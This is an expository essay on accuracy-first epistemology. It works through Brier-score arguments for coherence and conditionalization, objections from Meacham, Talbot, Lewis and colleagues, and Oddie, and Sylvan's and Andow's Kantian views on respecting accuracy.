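Greaves and Wallace assumed that when a person learns something, she can tell exactly what she has learned. Many philosophers doubt that people always can. In an example from Timothy Williamson, someone glimpses a distant clock with no markings. It reads 4:05, but she learns only that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06. If it had read 4:06, she would have learned that the time was between 4:05 and 4:07. She could easily mistake one of these bodies of evidence for the other.

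Miriam Schoenfield showed that in such cases the plan with the greatest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on a description of one's evidence rather than on the evidence itself. Suppose the clock shows only whole minutes, and her evidence is that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06. Conditionalizing on that evidence leaves three possible times, but conditionalizing on the fact that it is her evidence leaves only 4:05, because she has exactly that evidence only when the clock reads 4:05. Schoenfield's plan would therefore make her certain of the minute after a glimpse that does not seem to justify certainty.

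Schultheis objects that this result concerns people who succeed in following the plan. Someone who adopts it may misidentify her evidence and become certain of the wrong minute. But Schultheis argues that if a person is confident enough that she will identify her evidence correctly, she should still expect a version of the bolder plan to be more accurate than ordinary conditionalization.

If she spreads her credence equally over three minutes, one of which is right, her total Brier penalty is about 0.67. Being certain of one minute gives her a penalty of 0 if she is right and 2 if she is wrong. Suppose that when she misidentifies her evidence, she is off by only one minute, so the true time is still among the three. Then certainty has the lower expected penalty whenever she is more than two-thirds confident of identifying her evidence correctly.

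A defender of accuracy could deny that people can be mistaken about their evidence in this way, or accept that ordinary conditionalization is not always rational. Neither is absurd, but each has a drawback. The second would mean that pursuing accuracy sometimes favours more confidence than the evidence seems to support.

### Why the score does not choose between the doctors

Even where the theorem about updating holds, it does not show that the physician's credence is better than her colleague's. If expected penalties are calculated using the physician's credence, her 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.09 and her colleague's 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.73. The figures are reversed if the colleague's credence is used instead. Each expects to be more accurate than the other, as strict propriety guarantees.

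Someone could arrive at the colleague's credence of 0.1 by conditionalizing on the test results rather than ignoring them. Suppose a fourth doctor began with the opinion that the test works backwards, so that healthy patients usually test positive and infected ones usually test negative. His credence was 0.05 that the patient was infected and would test positive, and 0.45 that she was healthy and would test positive. After the positive result, his credence that she is infected becomes 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. He is coherent and has updated exactly as Greaves and Wallace recommend. His fault is that he had no reason to think the test works backwards.

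To criticise the fourth doctor, we need a norm for the credences people start with. Pettigrew has proposed one based on caution. He argues that before people have any evidence, they should choose the credences whose worst possible penalty is as small as possible, which means spreading their credence equally over all the possibilities. This would rule out the fourth doctor's starting point, but it would also rule out the physician's. There are four possibilities, because the patient may be infected or healthy and the result may be positive or negative. Someone who gives each a credence of 0.25 has a credence of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 in infection after a positive result, the same as before the test, so she would learn nothing about the patient from it. To do better, she has to use information about the test's reliability, and we need a norm for how to use it.

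A similar gap appears when we score outright beliefs. The worse a false belief is relative to how good a true one is, the more probable something must be before it is worth believing. A ratio of nine to one, for example, gave a threshold of 0.9. Siscoe adds that a false belief must be worse than a true one is good, or else believing both p and not-p would be at least as good as suspending judgement.

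But the ratio does not determine which probability has to reach the threshold. Kevin Dorst uses the believer's own credences, while Kenny Easwaran treats the probabilities as a way of representing her set of beliefs. If we use the believer's credences, the fourth doctor ought to believe that his patient is healthy. If we use the probabilities that the evidence supports, we get the right answer, but we have assumed that evidence should govern belief instead of explaining why it should.

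### When dominance conflicts with evidence

So far, the arguments from accuracy have left open which coherent credences to have. In 2012 Easwaran and Fitelson argued that these arguments can also conflict with the evidence. Suppose a person's evidence requires her to have a credence of exactly 0.2 in p, perhaps because she knows that p has a 20 per cent chance of being true. She has that credence, but her credence in not-p is 0.7. She is incoherent, so some coherent credences dominate hers.

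Her total penalty is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 if p is true, and 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 if it is false. Coherent credences of *x* in p and 1 − *x* in not-p have a total penalty of 2(1 − *x*)² if p is true and 2*x*² if it is false. Both penalties are lower than hers only if *x* is between about 0.248 and 0.255, so every coherent pair of credences that dominates hers has the wrong credence in p.

The natural way for her to become coherent is to keep her credence in p at 0.2 and raise her credence in not-p to 0.8. But these credences don't dominate her current ones, because they would be less accurate if p were true. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 are certain to be more accurate than her current ones, but they are also certain to violate her evidence, so she might reasonably decline to adopt them. Fitelson calls this an "evidential gap" in the argument for probabilism. Joyce has to show that the demands of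 evidence and coherence can never conflict when accuracy is scored with a strictly proper measure.

One could object that the example is impossible, because evidence that p has a 20 per cent chance is also evidence that not-p has an 80 per cent chance. This is surely right about ordinary cases, but the objection depends on the assumption that evidential support obeys the laws of probability. If we may assume that, and also that credences should match evidential support, we don't need the argument from accuracy to show that credences should be coherent.

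A more promising reply starts from people who have no evidence yet. They have no evidence that rules out the credences that dominate theirs, so the argument shows that they should begin with coherent credences. If they then learn only by conditionalizing, they will stay coherent and never arrive at 0.2 and 0.7. This would close the gap between evidence and coherence for anyone who accepts conditionalization. But it would give no grounds for criticising the fourth doctor, who also began with coherent credences and conditionalized.

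Joyce and Pettigrew deny that matching credences to evidence is a separate goal that could compete with accuracy. In Joyce's view, as Meacham explains in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, bringing one's credences into line with the known chances is an essential part of pursuing accuracy rationally. Pettigrew gives the more detailed reply. He keeps accuracy as the only value but changes the principle of choice. Instead of asking which credences do better whatever the truth turns out to be, he asks which have a lower expected penalty according to every chance distribution that is possible given the person's evidence. In the example, she knows that the chance of p is 0.2:

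| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.320 |

Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 are better than hers, but 0.2 and 0.8 are better still. Pettigrew proves a general result of this kind for the Principal Principle, a norm David Lewis formulated in 1980. Roughly, the norm is that a person who knows the chance of something should have a matching credence, unless she has further evidence, such as having seen the outcome. If the physician knows that patients like hers have a 90 per cent chance of being infected, the Principal Principle favours her 0.9 over the colleague's 0.1, which the earlier arguments could not do.

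### Meacham's criticisms

Meacham doubts that these derivations rest on accuracy alone and that they can all succeed together. Pettigrew uses a different principle of choice for each norm, and the principles can conflict. Suppose again that p is known to have a 20 per cent chance. Under the cautious principle, people should minimise their worst possible penalty, so they should have a credence of 0.5 in both p and not-p, which keeps the penalty from exceeding 0.50. Under the principle about chances, they should have credences of 0.2 in p and 0.8 in not-p, for which the penalty could be as high as 1.28.

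Pettigrew suggests applying the principle about chances first. Meacham replies that the order can affect which credences are permissible, so we need a reason for choosing one order over another. He thinks being dominated should count against a person's credences only if nothing counts against the credences that dominate them. If both of Pettigrew's principles matter, then under fairly mild assumptions each counts against the credences that the other favours, and neither derivation succeeds. This is a serious problem for deriving every norm at once, but less serious for someone who gives up the cautious principle and keeps the one about chances.

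Meacham's main complaint applies to that position too. Pettigrew holds that deriving a norm from a measure of accuracy and a principle of choice justifies the norm by accuracy alone. Meacham points out that the principle of choice might bring in considerations other than accuracy. Suppose we add to the dominance principle a rule against having a lower credence in God's existence than one could have. Together with the Brier score, this expanded principle implies that everyone should be certain that God exists. Nobody would say that the pursuit of accuracy had established this, and a similar rule would require certainty that goblins exist. The principle Pettigrew uses to derive the Principal Principle refers explicitly to chances and to the person's total evidence, so he has to explain why someone who cares only about accuracy should accept it.

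A defender might compare someone who cares only about accuracy to an investor who cares only about money. The investor should pay attention to evidence about which companies will do well, but this does not show that she values evidence for its own sake. Similarly, a principle of choice can refer to evidence without introducing a second value.

This is a fair reply to the suspicion that Pettigrew has relied on a second value without saying so, but it does not complete the explanation. When we advise the investor to maximise her expected profit, we usually assume that her credences about the companies are reasonable. We can assume this because we leave the question of which credences are reasonable to epistemology. An epistemologist who uses the same method to answer that question cannot make this assumption.

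Meacham asks a related question about what kind of "ought" these arguments establish. It cannot be the objective one, by which people should believe whatever is true. If it concerns what a person should believe given what she ought to think is true, the argument threatens to be circular. The arguments usually concern what she should believe given her actual credences, but then two people with the same credences should believe the same things, even if their evidence differs. For example, if two doctors both have a credence of 0.5 that a patient is infected, and one has just read a conclusive report of the infection, only that doctor should now be certain. Their present credences don't explain this difference.

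We could avoid this consequence by adopting Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's view that a person's evidence is whatever she is certain of. Two people with the same credences would then always have the same evidence. But suppose that a rock hits someone on the head and leaves her certain that unicorns exist. On this view, she has gained evidence of unicorns and should revise her other opinions to fit. Most people who think that evidence matters would deny that the injury gave her any evidence of unicorns.

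It may be better to accept the circularity and limit its damage. Suppose we take for granted that the test results support infection to degree 0.9. If we use that probability to calculate expected penalties, strict propriety implies that a credence of 0.9 has the lowest, and the colleague's 0.1 has a much higher one. Accuracy would then explain why someone should match her credence to the support she has, but not what makes her evidence support 0.9. That would still explain the norm in the sense that interests us here. But the explanation depends on calculating the colleague's expected penalties with the evidence's probabilities rather than his own. If he asks why he should use them, we can't answer that they lead to greater expected accuracy, because by his own probabilities they don't.

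Meacham's last criticism concerns chances in particular. Consider a person who thinks that a proposition F has either a one-in-four chance, to which she gives a credence of 2/3, or a one-in-two chance, to which she gives 1/3. The Principal Principle requires her credence in F to be the average of these chances, weighted by her credences:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

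Suppose that a person's credence in one proposition matches its known chance, as the Principal Principle requires, and that her credence in some unrelated proposition, G, is 1/2. If the known chance is not 1/2, swapping the two credences would violate the principle. But each set of credences has the same expected accuracy when calculated using those credences, and a measure of accuracy is not supposed to depend on what propositions are about. Meacham concludes that a norm that treats claims about chance as special cannot rest on accuracy alone.

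Pettigrew has suggested that credences might count as perfectly accurate when they match the chances rather than the truth. Meacham calls this a "bait and switch". Veritism was attractive because it explained everything by closeness to the truth. If we may redefine accuracy as closeness to the chances, we could equally redefine it as closeness to Donald Trump's opinions, and derive a norm of agreeing with him. Chances obviously have more to do with truth than Trump's opinions do, but Meacham thinks defenders need to explain the connection rather than assume it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concedes that Pettigrew's derivation does not explain why chances deserve such deference.

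### Adding up accuracy

Two further objections concern the premise that accuracy is the only fundamental value. One arises when we compare people who have opinions about different things. The dominance argument compares sets of credences in the same propositions, but if accuracy is what matters, we should also be able to say whether having more opinions would be an improvement.

The Brier penalty gives strange results when it is used to compare people with different numbers of opinions. Someone with credences of 0.5 in p and 0.5 in not-p has a total penalty of 0.50. If she had no opinion about not-p, her total would be 0.25, and if she had no opinions at all, it would be zero. Averaging the penalties does not help, because the best average would belong to someone whose only opinion was complete certainty in a trivial truth, such as that it is either raining or not raining.

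We could avoid this by giving each accurate credence a positive value and adding up the values. But Brian Talbot argues that this leads to an epistemic version of Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Parfit observed that if we add up well-being, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Likewise, if we add up accuracy, a person with enough slightly accurate credences about trivial matters would be epistemically better off than someone with a deep understanding of physics. Giving more weight to important subjects only raises the number of trivial credences needed. If an accurate credence about the origin of species counts for a million times as much as one about a blade of grass, accurate credences about a little over a million blades of grass will outweigh it.

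Talbot thinks the only plausible way out is to say that accuracy about some propositions has no value, or almost none. He proves that this is incompatible with the standard arguments for probabilism. In the simplest case, if accuracy about blades of grass is worth nothing, then someone with credence 0.6 in both a proposition about them and its negation loses nothing by being incoherent, and no other credences dominate hers. Yet she seems just as irrational as someone who is incoherent about physics. Talbot concludes that accuracy-first epistemologists cannot show that all of everyone's credences should be coherent.

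A defender might refuse to compare people who have opinions on different questions, and say that accuracy only governs what to think about a question once one has a view on it. This fits ordinary judgements, since nobody thinks a person is irrational for having no opinion about her lawn. It also resembles Gélineau's proposal that justification does not require people to accumulate true beliefs. But the restriction is hard to justify if accurate credences are goods we should produce. It would make more sense if the value of accuracy called for something other than producing as much of it as possible.

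### Scientific progress

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-first epistemology and scientific progress*, object that people can make epistemic progress while becoming less accurate. Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses is true, and a scientist's credences in them are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The first is true, though she doesn't know it. An experiment then rules out the third but gives no evidence about which of the other two is true. She conditionalizes, and her credences become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. She has eliminated a falsehood and become more confident of the truth, but her total Brier penalty has risen from 1.102 to 1.125 because she has become much more confident of the remaining falsehood.

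Lewis and colleagues argue that this happens all the time in science. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women in a maternity ward died of childbed fever when doctors washed their hands. Most doctors blamed bad air for the disease and Semmelweis blamed particles from corpses, but the real cause was microbes. Lewis and colleagues imagine a typical doctor who began with a credence of 0.2 that the disease travelled on hands and 0.01 that microbes carried it. If he had accepted that it travelled on hands, he would have become almost certain of Semmelweis's false theory. His total penalty over all sixteen propositions that can be built from these two claims would have risen from 6.648 to 7.840. Yet ignoring Semmelweis was a tragedy, and it seems to have been an epistemic failure as well as a practical one.

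A veritist can answer that the doctor would have been unlucky. In the example of the three hypotheses, the scientist's expected penalty before the experiment is about 0.61. If the experiment will reveal only whether the third hypothesis is true, she expects the penalty to fall to about 0.21. So she has good reason to do the experiment and update on the result, even if she ends up less accurate. A veritist could likewise say that the doctors should have accepted the evidence, whether or not it would have brought them closer to the truth.

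This seems a good defence of the norm for updating, but Lewis and colleagues are making a claim about value. They think the doctors would actually have been epistemically better off believing Semmelweis. They also deny that such cases are rare bad luck. Scientists usually test the hypotheses they find plausible, and the truth is often something nobody yet takes seriously. If the Brier score measures epistemic value, much of what we call scientific progress left scientists worse off for a time.

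Another response is to give extra credit to beliefs whose content is close to the truth. Semmelweis's theory was false, but it was right that the disease travels on hands. Jeffrey Dunn proposes giving more weight to basic claims, which here are that the disease travels on hands and that microbes carry it. If only those claims and their negations count, accepting the evidence reduces the doctor's penalty by about 40 per cent.

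This does not help with every case. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water, and physicists took his result to refute Newton's particle theory and confirm Huygens's wave theory. On the modern view, light comes in discrete units and also obeys a wave equation, so each theory was partly right. Lewis and colleagues consider a physicist who gave the two theories equal credence and their combination almost none. Once he rules out Newton's theory, his penalty rises from 5.400 to 6.152 on the ordinary Brier score and from 1.420 to 2.188 on Dunn's version.

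Graham Oddie raises a more general difficulty for anyone who wants a measure of accuracy to reward closeness in content to the truth. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose that one person is certain that it has two, and another divides her credence equally between two and three. Oddie thinks that the first person is closer to the truth, but the Brier score gives her the larger penalty, 2 rather than 1.5. He proves that no strictly proper measure can satisfy the principle behind his judgement, that concentrating one's credence on the false hypothesis closest to the truth never makes one less accurate. Anyone who accepts this principle therefore has to give up strict propriety as a condition on epistemic value, along with the standard arguments for coherence and conditionalization that rely on it.

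## Respect for accuracy

Someone who understood the value of friendship would not betray a friend, even if doing so would lead to several new friendships. Sylvan, who adapts this example from T. M. Scanlon, thinks accuracy is valuable in a similar way. On this view, people should respond to accuracy primarily by respecting it, and any reason they have to produce more of it is secondary.

He calls this view Epistemic Kantianism, after a reading of Kant's ethics on which moral duties rest on the value of persons and the proper response to that value is to treat persons with respect. If the basic response were instead to produce more persons, having babies would be close to a basic moral duty.

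### The theory

Sylvan combines three claims:

1. Justified beliefs are justified because they manifest certain ways of valuing whatever has fundamental epistemic value.
2. The fundamental way of valuing it is to respect it.
3. Accuracy is the fundamental epistemic value.

A veritist who wants to promote accuracy already accepts the claim about accuracy and could also accept the claim about justification. She has to reject the claim about respect, so most of the debate is about that claim.

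In 1977, Stephen Darwall distinguished two meanings of "respect". Appraisal respect is high esteem, which is usually what someone means when she says that she respects Barack Obama. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something appropriate weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A person can have recognition respect for the law, or for a colleague's feelings, without admiring either.

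In epistemic Kantianism, respect for accuracy is something close to recognition respect. People respect accuracy by giving it appropriate weight when they form beliefs, which they do by believing on the basis of their evidence. This doesn't require any love of truth. In *Veritism Unswamped*, Sylvan gives the example of Sal, who thinks carelessly and believes whatever he finds comforting. We can criticise Sal for caring too little about accuracy in his thinking without demanding that he feel passionate about it.

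This theory gives a simple account of the trade-offs that cause trouble for consequentialists. The scientist who could win a grant by making herself believe in God would gain many true beliefs, but she would have to disregard the truth about whether God exists, much as someone might betray one friend to gain several others.

### Three ways of responding to accuracy

Darwall's definition leaves open what counts as appropriate weight. Sylvan's answer is that people give a value appropriate weight by complying with the reasons related to it. For accuracy, these reasons are indications of what is true. A person's own beliefs may indicate one thing, her evidence another, and the full set of facts a third, so he distinguishes three responses:

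| Response to accuracy | What has to favour the opinion | What the opinion then has |
|---|---|---|
| Weak respect | The person's other beliefs | A kind of coherence |
| Strong respect | Her evidence | Justification |
| Adherence | Both her evidence and the facts, including facts she does not know | A kind of knowledge |

In each case she must also comply with these reasons, not merely conform to them. The doctor who settles on a credence of 0.9 because nine is her lucky number does not strongly respect accuracy, even though her evidence favours exactly that credence.

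The doctor who began with the groundless opinion that the test works backwards concludes that his patient is probably healthy. He weakly respects accuracy, because his conclusion fits his other opinions and he holds it because of them. Sylvan thinks there is something good about this sort of conscientiousness, though not a large achievement. The doctor who follows the test results strongly respects accuracy, even if her patient turns out to be healthy. If she also sees a rash on the patient's arm and believes on that basis that there is a rash, she adheres to accuracy, because she is responding to the fact that makes her belief true.

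Adherence, which Sylvan calls "compliance" in *Veritism Unswamped*, requires more than a justified belief that happens to be true. In an example from that paper, a reliable source tells Doris that her friend Jim likes the films of Nicolas Roeg, so she buys him Roeg's *The Man Who Fell to Earth*. The source was wrong, but Jim has recently become obsessed with David Bowie, who stars in the film. Elise buys Jim the same film because she knows he loves Bowie. Both women respond well to their evidence and choose good presents, but Doris succeeds by luck. A justified belief can be true by the same sort of luck, and most epistemologists since Edmund Gettier have denied that such a belief is knowledge.

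Sylvan limits his account to "reflective" knowledge, which depends on responding to reasons. He thinks there is also a simpler kind, which animals have, and that this kind may not be subject to norms at all.

Strong respect is the response that matters for justification. The argument that connects them is short:

1. Whether an opinion is justified depends on whether it manifests the response that people fundamentally owe to fundamental epistemic value.
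2. Accuracy is the fundamental epistemic value, and the response people fundamentally owe to it is respect.
3. So an opinion is justified if and only if it manifests respect for accuracy.

Anyone who doubts that people owe respect to accuracy will reject the second premise. Sylvan therefore offers three more arguments, each about something he thinks respect explains better than promotion does.

### The careful thinker who is deceived

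In his doctoral dissertation, *Respect for Truth and the Normativity of Epistemic Rationality*, Sylvan uses an example from Bernard Williams to raise a puzzle about rationality. Bernie's glass looks as if it contains gin and tonic, but someone has filled it with petrol. Bernie is perfectly rational to plan to take a sip, although he has a conclusive reason not to. We can excuse him, but it is not obvious what was good about his being rational.

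There is a similar puzzle about the demon's victim, who weighs her evidence as carefully as the physician does and gets almost everything wrong. If accuracy is the fundamental value, and careful thinking brings her none of it, a veritist seems to have no reason to say that she is more than excusable. Sylvan argues that respect provides one:

1. The victim has a real justification for her beliefs, not a mere excuse.
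2. If beliefs were justified by their connection with the production of accuracy, she would have a real justification only because her methods work in some other world, or because they seem to work in hers.
3. Success in a distant world is irrelevant to what she should believe in her own, and seeming to produce something good is not itself good.
4. By following her evidence, she respects accuracy, whatever the results.
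5. So if respect is the response that people fundamentally owe to accuracy, she really does respond to it as she should.

In support of the third premise, *Veritism Unswamped* says that seeming good is not a way of being good, just as seeming rich is not a way of being rich.

The argument works only if respect depends on how things appear to a person and she is in fact required to show it. Sylvan (2020), in *Respect and the reality of apparent reasons*, gives an example. Suppose that a woman and her partner, Kris, have agreed to see nobody else. Kris, who has a background in acting, worries that she would cheat if she had the chance, and flirts with her in a coffee shop while disguised as a stranger. She goes on a date with the stranger while Kris is supposedly out of town. She has not cheated, because her date was Kris. But she really has failed to respect their relationship, and if Kris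 revealed the truth and accused her of this, she could hardly defend herself by pointing out who her date was.

The example shows that doing what appears to violate one duty can actually violate another. It is less clear that this is true of accuracy. Kris can be wronged and can complain, but nobody has a complaint against a man who guesses carelessly at the number of ducks in the world. Still, respect does not always seem to require someone who can be wronged. A vandal who slashes what she thinks is a Rembrandt shows contempt for art even if the painting is a worthless copy.

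The argument also depends on the premise that the victim's beliefs are justified. Timothy Williamson and Littlejohn think that people in her position have only an excuse, and Sylvan grants that intuitions about such cases are open to challenge. The example therefore gives a good reason to prefer respect to promotion only to those who share the intuition that she is justified.

### The swamping problem

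Suppose two doctors correctly believe that a patient is infected, one because of the test results and the other because of her lucky number. The first doctor's belief seems epistemically better, but a veritist may have trouble explaining why. If good methods are valuable only because they lead to true beliefs, a good method seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true.

Linda Zagzebski illustrated the difficulty in 1999 with an analogy. A reliable coffee machine is worth having because it makes good coffee. But if two cups of coffee are equally good, the one from the reliable machine is no better than the one from a machine that usually makes bad coffee. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the goodness of the coffee swamps any value it might get from its source. The problem for veritists is this:

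1. Accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value.
2. Anything else with epistemic value has it only because it tends to produce accurate beliefs, or because it comes from something that does.
3. If a thing is already good in some respect, it is not made better by coming from a source whose only merit is producing things that are good in that respect.
4. So a true belief is no better for being justified.

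Alvin Goldman replied that people do sometimes value things for coming from a good source. For instance, they will pay much more for a Rolex than for an equally good Casio. Sylvan answers that a Rolex is also a status symbol with a high resale value, and that without those advantages it would be irrational to prefer it to an identical watch.

As Ward Jones pointed out in 1997, the problem extends beyond reliabilism to anyone who values justification only as a means to truth, including people who think that justification depends on the believer's own perspective. Sylvan (2013), in *Internalist Values and the Fundamental Epistemic Value*, reports Duncan Pritchard's view that a veritist can escape the problem only by abandoning veritism, denying that knowledge is epistemically better than mere true belief, or saying that knowledge is better in some non-epistemic way.

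Sylvan rejects the second premise, borrowing an idea from the moral philosopher Thomas Hurka. For example, beauty is good, and so is appreciating it. Appreciation is good only because beauty is, but it doesn't have to produce any beauty. More generally, if something is good, then fitting ways of valuing it are also good, and so are the acts and attitudes that manifest them.

The value of respect for accuracy isn't swamped by the value of accuracy itself. Suppose Alice helps someone because she values helping people, and Beatrice gives the same help as a publicity stunt. Alice's act is better. Likewise, if two beliefs are true but only one manifests respect for accuracy, that one is better.

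The solution also explains why a justified false belief is better than an unjustified one. A bad cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. So if only the reliability of her method could give value to the physician's false belief about her healthy patient, the belief would have none. But her belief can still manifest respect for accuracy, just as a failed attempt to help someone can still be admirable.

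One might object that a beautiful painting is no better for having been made by a painter who loved beauty. Sylvan replies that the painting may be only a product of the painter's love of beauty, not a manifestation of it. He thinks it would be reasonable to prefer a novel whose stylistic features a serious writer produced deliberately to one in which a hack produced the same features by accident. Whatever we think about novels, beliefs seem closer to Alice's act than to the coffee. The coffee is separate from the machine once poured, but the physician's belief depends on her reasons for as long as she bases it on them.

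### From the solution to a case against consequentialism

Sylvan argues that veritists who solve the swamping problem in this way should also give up consequentialism. He calls this the Scanlonian Argument:

1. If accuracy is fundamentally valuable, then valuing accuracy is also good, and its goodness derives from that of accuracy without being instrumental.
2. If so, the proper response to accuracy includes something other than producing it.
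3. If so, people are subject to a demand to value accuracy that does not rest on the results of doing so.
4. If there is such a demand, epistemic consequentialism is false.
5. So epistemic consequentialism is false.

Hurka developed his idea partly to help consequentialists, who could say that Alice's motive makes her act better without affecting whether the act is right. A veritist might similarly say that respect makes a belief more admirable, but that its justification still depends on the reliability of the process that formed it.

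Sylvan replies that not every positive attitude towards something good is itself good. Pleasure is good, but worshipping it is not, because worship is not a fitting response to pleasure. So if respect for accuracy is good, that must be because accuracy merits respect, and he thinks this already amounts to a demand that does not depend on results. Saying that people should respect accuracy in order to bring about more respect for it would not help, he thinks, because any duty to bring about respect would follow from the more basic duty to have it.

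The weakest part of the argument is the step from saying that a response is fitting to saying that it is required. It is fitting to admire a great painting, but someone who walks past it without a glance has not violated a requirement. *Veritism Unswamped* solves the swamping problem without arguing against consequentialism about what people ought to believe, so accepting its solution does not obviously commit anyone to the Scanlonian Argument.

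Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that people should respond to accuracy with respect in particular. In a review of work on epistemic consequentialism, Sylvan describes an alternative from Littlejohn. On this view, people ought to have certain beliefs because those beliefs serve an aim or perform a function, but this doesn't license unacceptable trade-offs. Sylvan argues that respect is preferable to such alternatives because it is the simplest response that would explain everything the argument starts from.

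### Why nobody has to collect truths

If accurate beliefs were goods to produce, people would apparently have a reason to acquire as many as they could, including beliefs about individual blades of grass. Few people think they have such a reason. Yet anyone who forms a belief about a blade of grass should form it properly.

Sylvan compares this with Jan Narveson's point about population. People ought to treat existing people well, but they have no obligation to create more people in order to treat them well. Similarly, people ought to ensure that their opinions are accurate, but they have no general obligation to form additional accurate opinions. By "ensure" he means something like "certify". A person cannot always make her opinions accurate, but she can check them against her evidence.

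A consequentialist might say that only interesting truths are worth having. But most of what people see around them is uninteresting, and false beliefs about it are still just as defective. A better reply is that people should promote a conditional state of affairs, believing something only if it is true, which would not require them to collect truths.

Sylvan thinks this is the wrong sort of explanation. We treat people well because they merit it, which also explains why we need not create more of them. We don't do it to bring about a state of affairs in which anyone who exists is treated well. He thinks accuracy has the same structure.

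This argument undermines promotion more than it supports respect. Gélineau also denies that people have to accumulate true beliefs, but because he thinks true beliefs aren't goods of the relevant sort. Sylvan's account has the advantage that he can say what is valuable about accuracy and still avoid the consequences of adding it up. Someone who respects accuracy doesn't have to think that enough accurate credences about grass would be better than a deep understanding of physics.

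More surprisingly, Sylvan thinks that a belief held against overwhelming evidence has nothing epistemically good about it, even if it turns out to be true. It may be useful, but that doesn't make it good as a belief. He also thinks that a false belief need not be epistemically bad if the believer respected accuracy in forming it.

This seems an odd thing for a veritist to say, since the lucky belief is accurate and veritists consider only accuracy fundamentally valuable. He holds that accuracy is fundamentally valuable as an ideal, and that particular beliefs get their value from how they respond to this ideal. He also leaves room for a milder view on which promoting accuracy is a secondary way of valuing it, so a lucky true belief could have some value. The milder view fits better with the ordinary thought that a doctor who guesses correctly has at least got something right.

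### Why expected inaccuracy matters

Sylvan agrees with accuracy-first epistemologists that credences should minimise expected inaccuracy, and he is willing to measure inaccuracy with the Brier score. The expectation has to be relative to the evidence. By that standard, the physician's credence of 0.9 does much better than her colleague's 0.1.

Suppose the patient is healthy, so the colleague's credence is the more accurate one. Someone who treats accuracy as a good to produce can easily explain why a low actual penalty is good, but she will find it harder to explain what was good about minimising the expected penalty here, because it led to a worse result. She can say that the physician's approach works well with other patients, but the demon's victim has no such record of success.

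Sylvan reverses the usual explanation by treating respect for accuracy as more fundamental. Minimising expected inaccuracy matters because that is what it is to respect accuracy when forming credences. On this view, the physician did something good in forming her opinion about this patient, regardless of her success with the other ninety.

He applies this requirement to each proposition separately. In the garden, Emily would reduce her total expected penalty by denying that she sees a child. But this would raise the penalty for that credence from 0 to 1, and lower penalties for her other credences would not make up for disregarding what she can plainly see.

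The theory also offers a reason, which the accuracy-first arguments did not, why the colleague should calculate with the evidence's probabilities when his own favour a credence of 0.1. If he uses his own, he respects accuracy only weakly, and a justified credence requires strong respect. To show that strong respect is better, *Veritism Unswamped* compares two people who value equality. One treats people in whatever ways she believes to be equal, although she would see, if she thought harder, that some of her beliefs were mistaken. The other treats people in the ways that her evidence suggests are equal. The second person does seem to take equality more seriously, but this may be because we already think that people should base their beliefs about equality on evidence.

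### Respect for one's own rational agency

Another theory modelled on Kant's ethics instead requires respect for rational agency, the capacity to choose and value ends. *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant's formula of humanity* (Andow 2023) begins with Kant's principle that people should always treat humanity (rational agency), in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. On this theory, people who make forbidden trade-offs fail to respect their own rational agency.

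Andow introduces the principle with a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd on a railway platform. Judy can distract him by making a loud noise, but the noise will also startle a nervous person, who will fall off a ledge and be killed by a train. In a second version, the nervous person's death distracts the gunman, rather than the noise. Judy uses the nervous person as a means only in the second version, and the principle can explain why making the noise would be wrong there even if it is permissible in the first.

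Applying the principle to belief requires two different explanations, depending on why the person makes the trade-off. In one of Andow's examples, Tatiana is the last child who believes in fairies. She does so on a whim, despite compelling evidence that there are none. But one fairy is left, and every time a child stops believing, there is a 50 per cent chance that a fairy dies. Her belief therefore helps to keep itself true, so even a consequentialist who cares only about accuracy on this one proposition would have to approve of it. Andow argues that Tatiana uses her rational agency as a mere means to satisfying a whim, because beliefs formed this way are likely to interfere with the pursuit of her ends.

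This doesn't apply to someone who accepts the truth fairy's offer, because having many more true beliefs would help her pursue her ends. Andow suggests that people may even have some duty to make such trades, just as they have some duty to improve themselves, but he objects to the deception. Suppose a woman wants to go down a steep water slide but is afraid of heights. A friend advises her to sit at the top until she feels ready, knowing that the slide is so slippery that she will go down at once. She gets what she wanted, but her friend has bypassed her reason. Someone who accepts the fairy's offer has to bypass her own reason in the same way. The part of her that plans the trade must get her to accept something as true for reasons unrelated to its truth, and the part that accepts it cannot know the plan.

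Andow doubts that Kant's other well-known test, whether everyone could act on the same principle, would forbid the trade. If everyone accepted such offers, people would have more true beliefs and be better sources of information. The test does count against believing on a whim, but it shows only that people should avoid doing so to some extent, whereas Andow thinks believing on a whim is never epistemically permissible.

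Andow's theory has the advantage that it bases the norm on something every believer has. But it does not explain why pointless beliefs are unjustified. If someone decides on a whim that the number of ducks in the world is even, her belief is unlikely to get in the way of anything she wants to do. Sylvan can say that this person disregards the truth about the ducks, which seems closer to what is wrong with her belief. Andow also does not defend Kant's principle, and presents the theory as a first step.

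### Whether respect explains the norm or renames it

Sylvan says that complying with the evidence justifies a belief because it manifests respect for accuracy. But he also understands strong respect for accuracy as complying with the evidence. One could object that his explanation is therefore circular, since it amounts to saying that complying with the evidence justifies a belief because it manifests compliance with the evidence.

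Sylvan replies that we can use familiar ideas about reasons to identify when someone respects accuracy, but those reasons matter because accuracy merits respect. Two properties can always occur together even though one explains why the other matters. In *Veritism Unswamped*, he compares complying with the evidence to the atoms that make up a beautiful painting. The atoms are not beautiful, and they have value only because they make up the painting. Similarly, compliance has value because it constitutes respect for accuracy.

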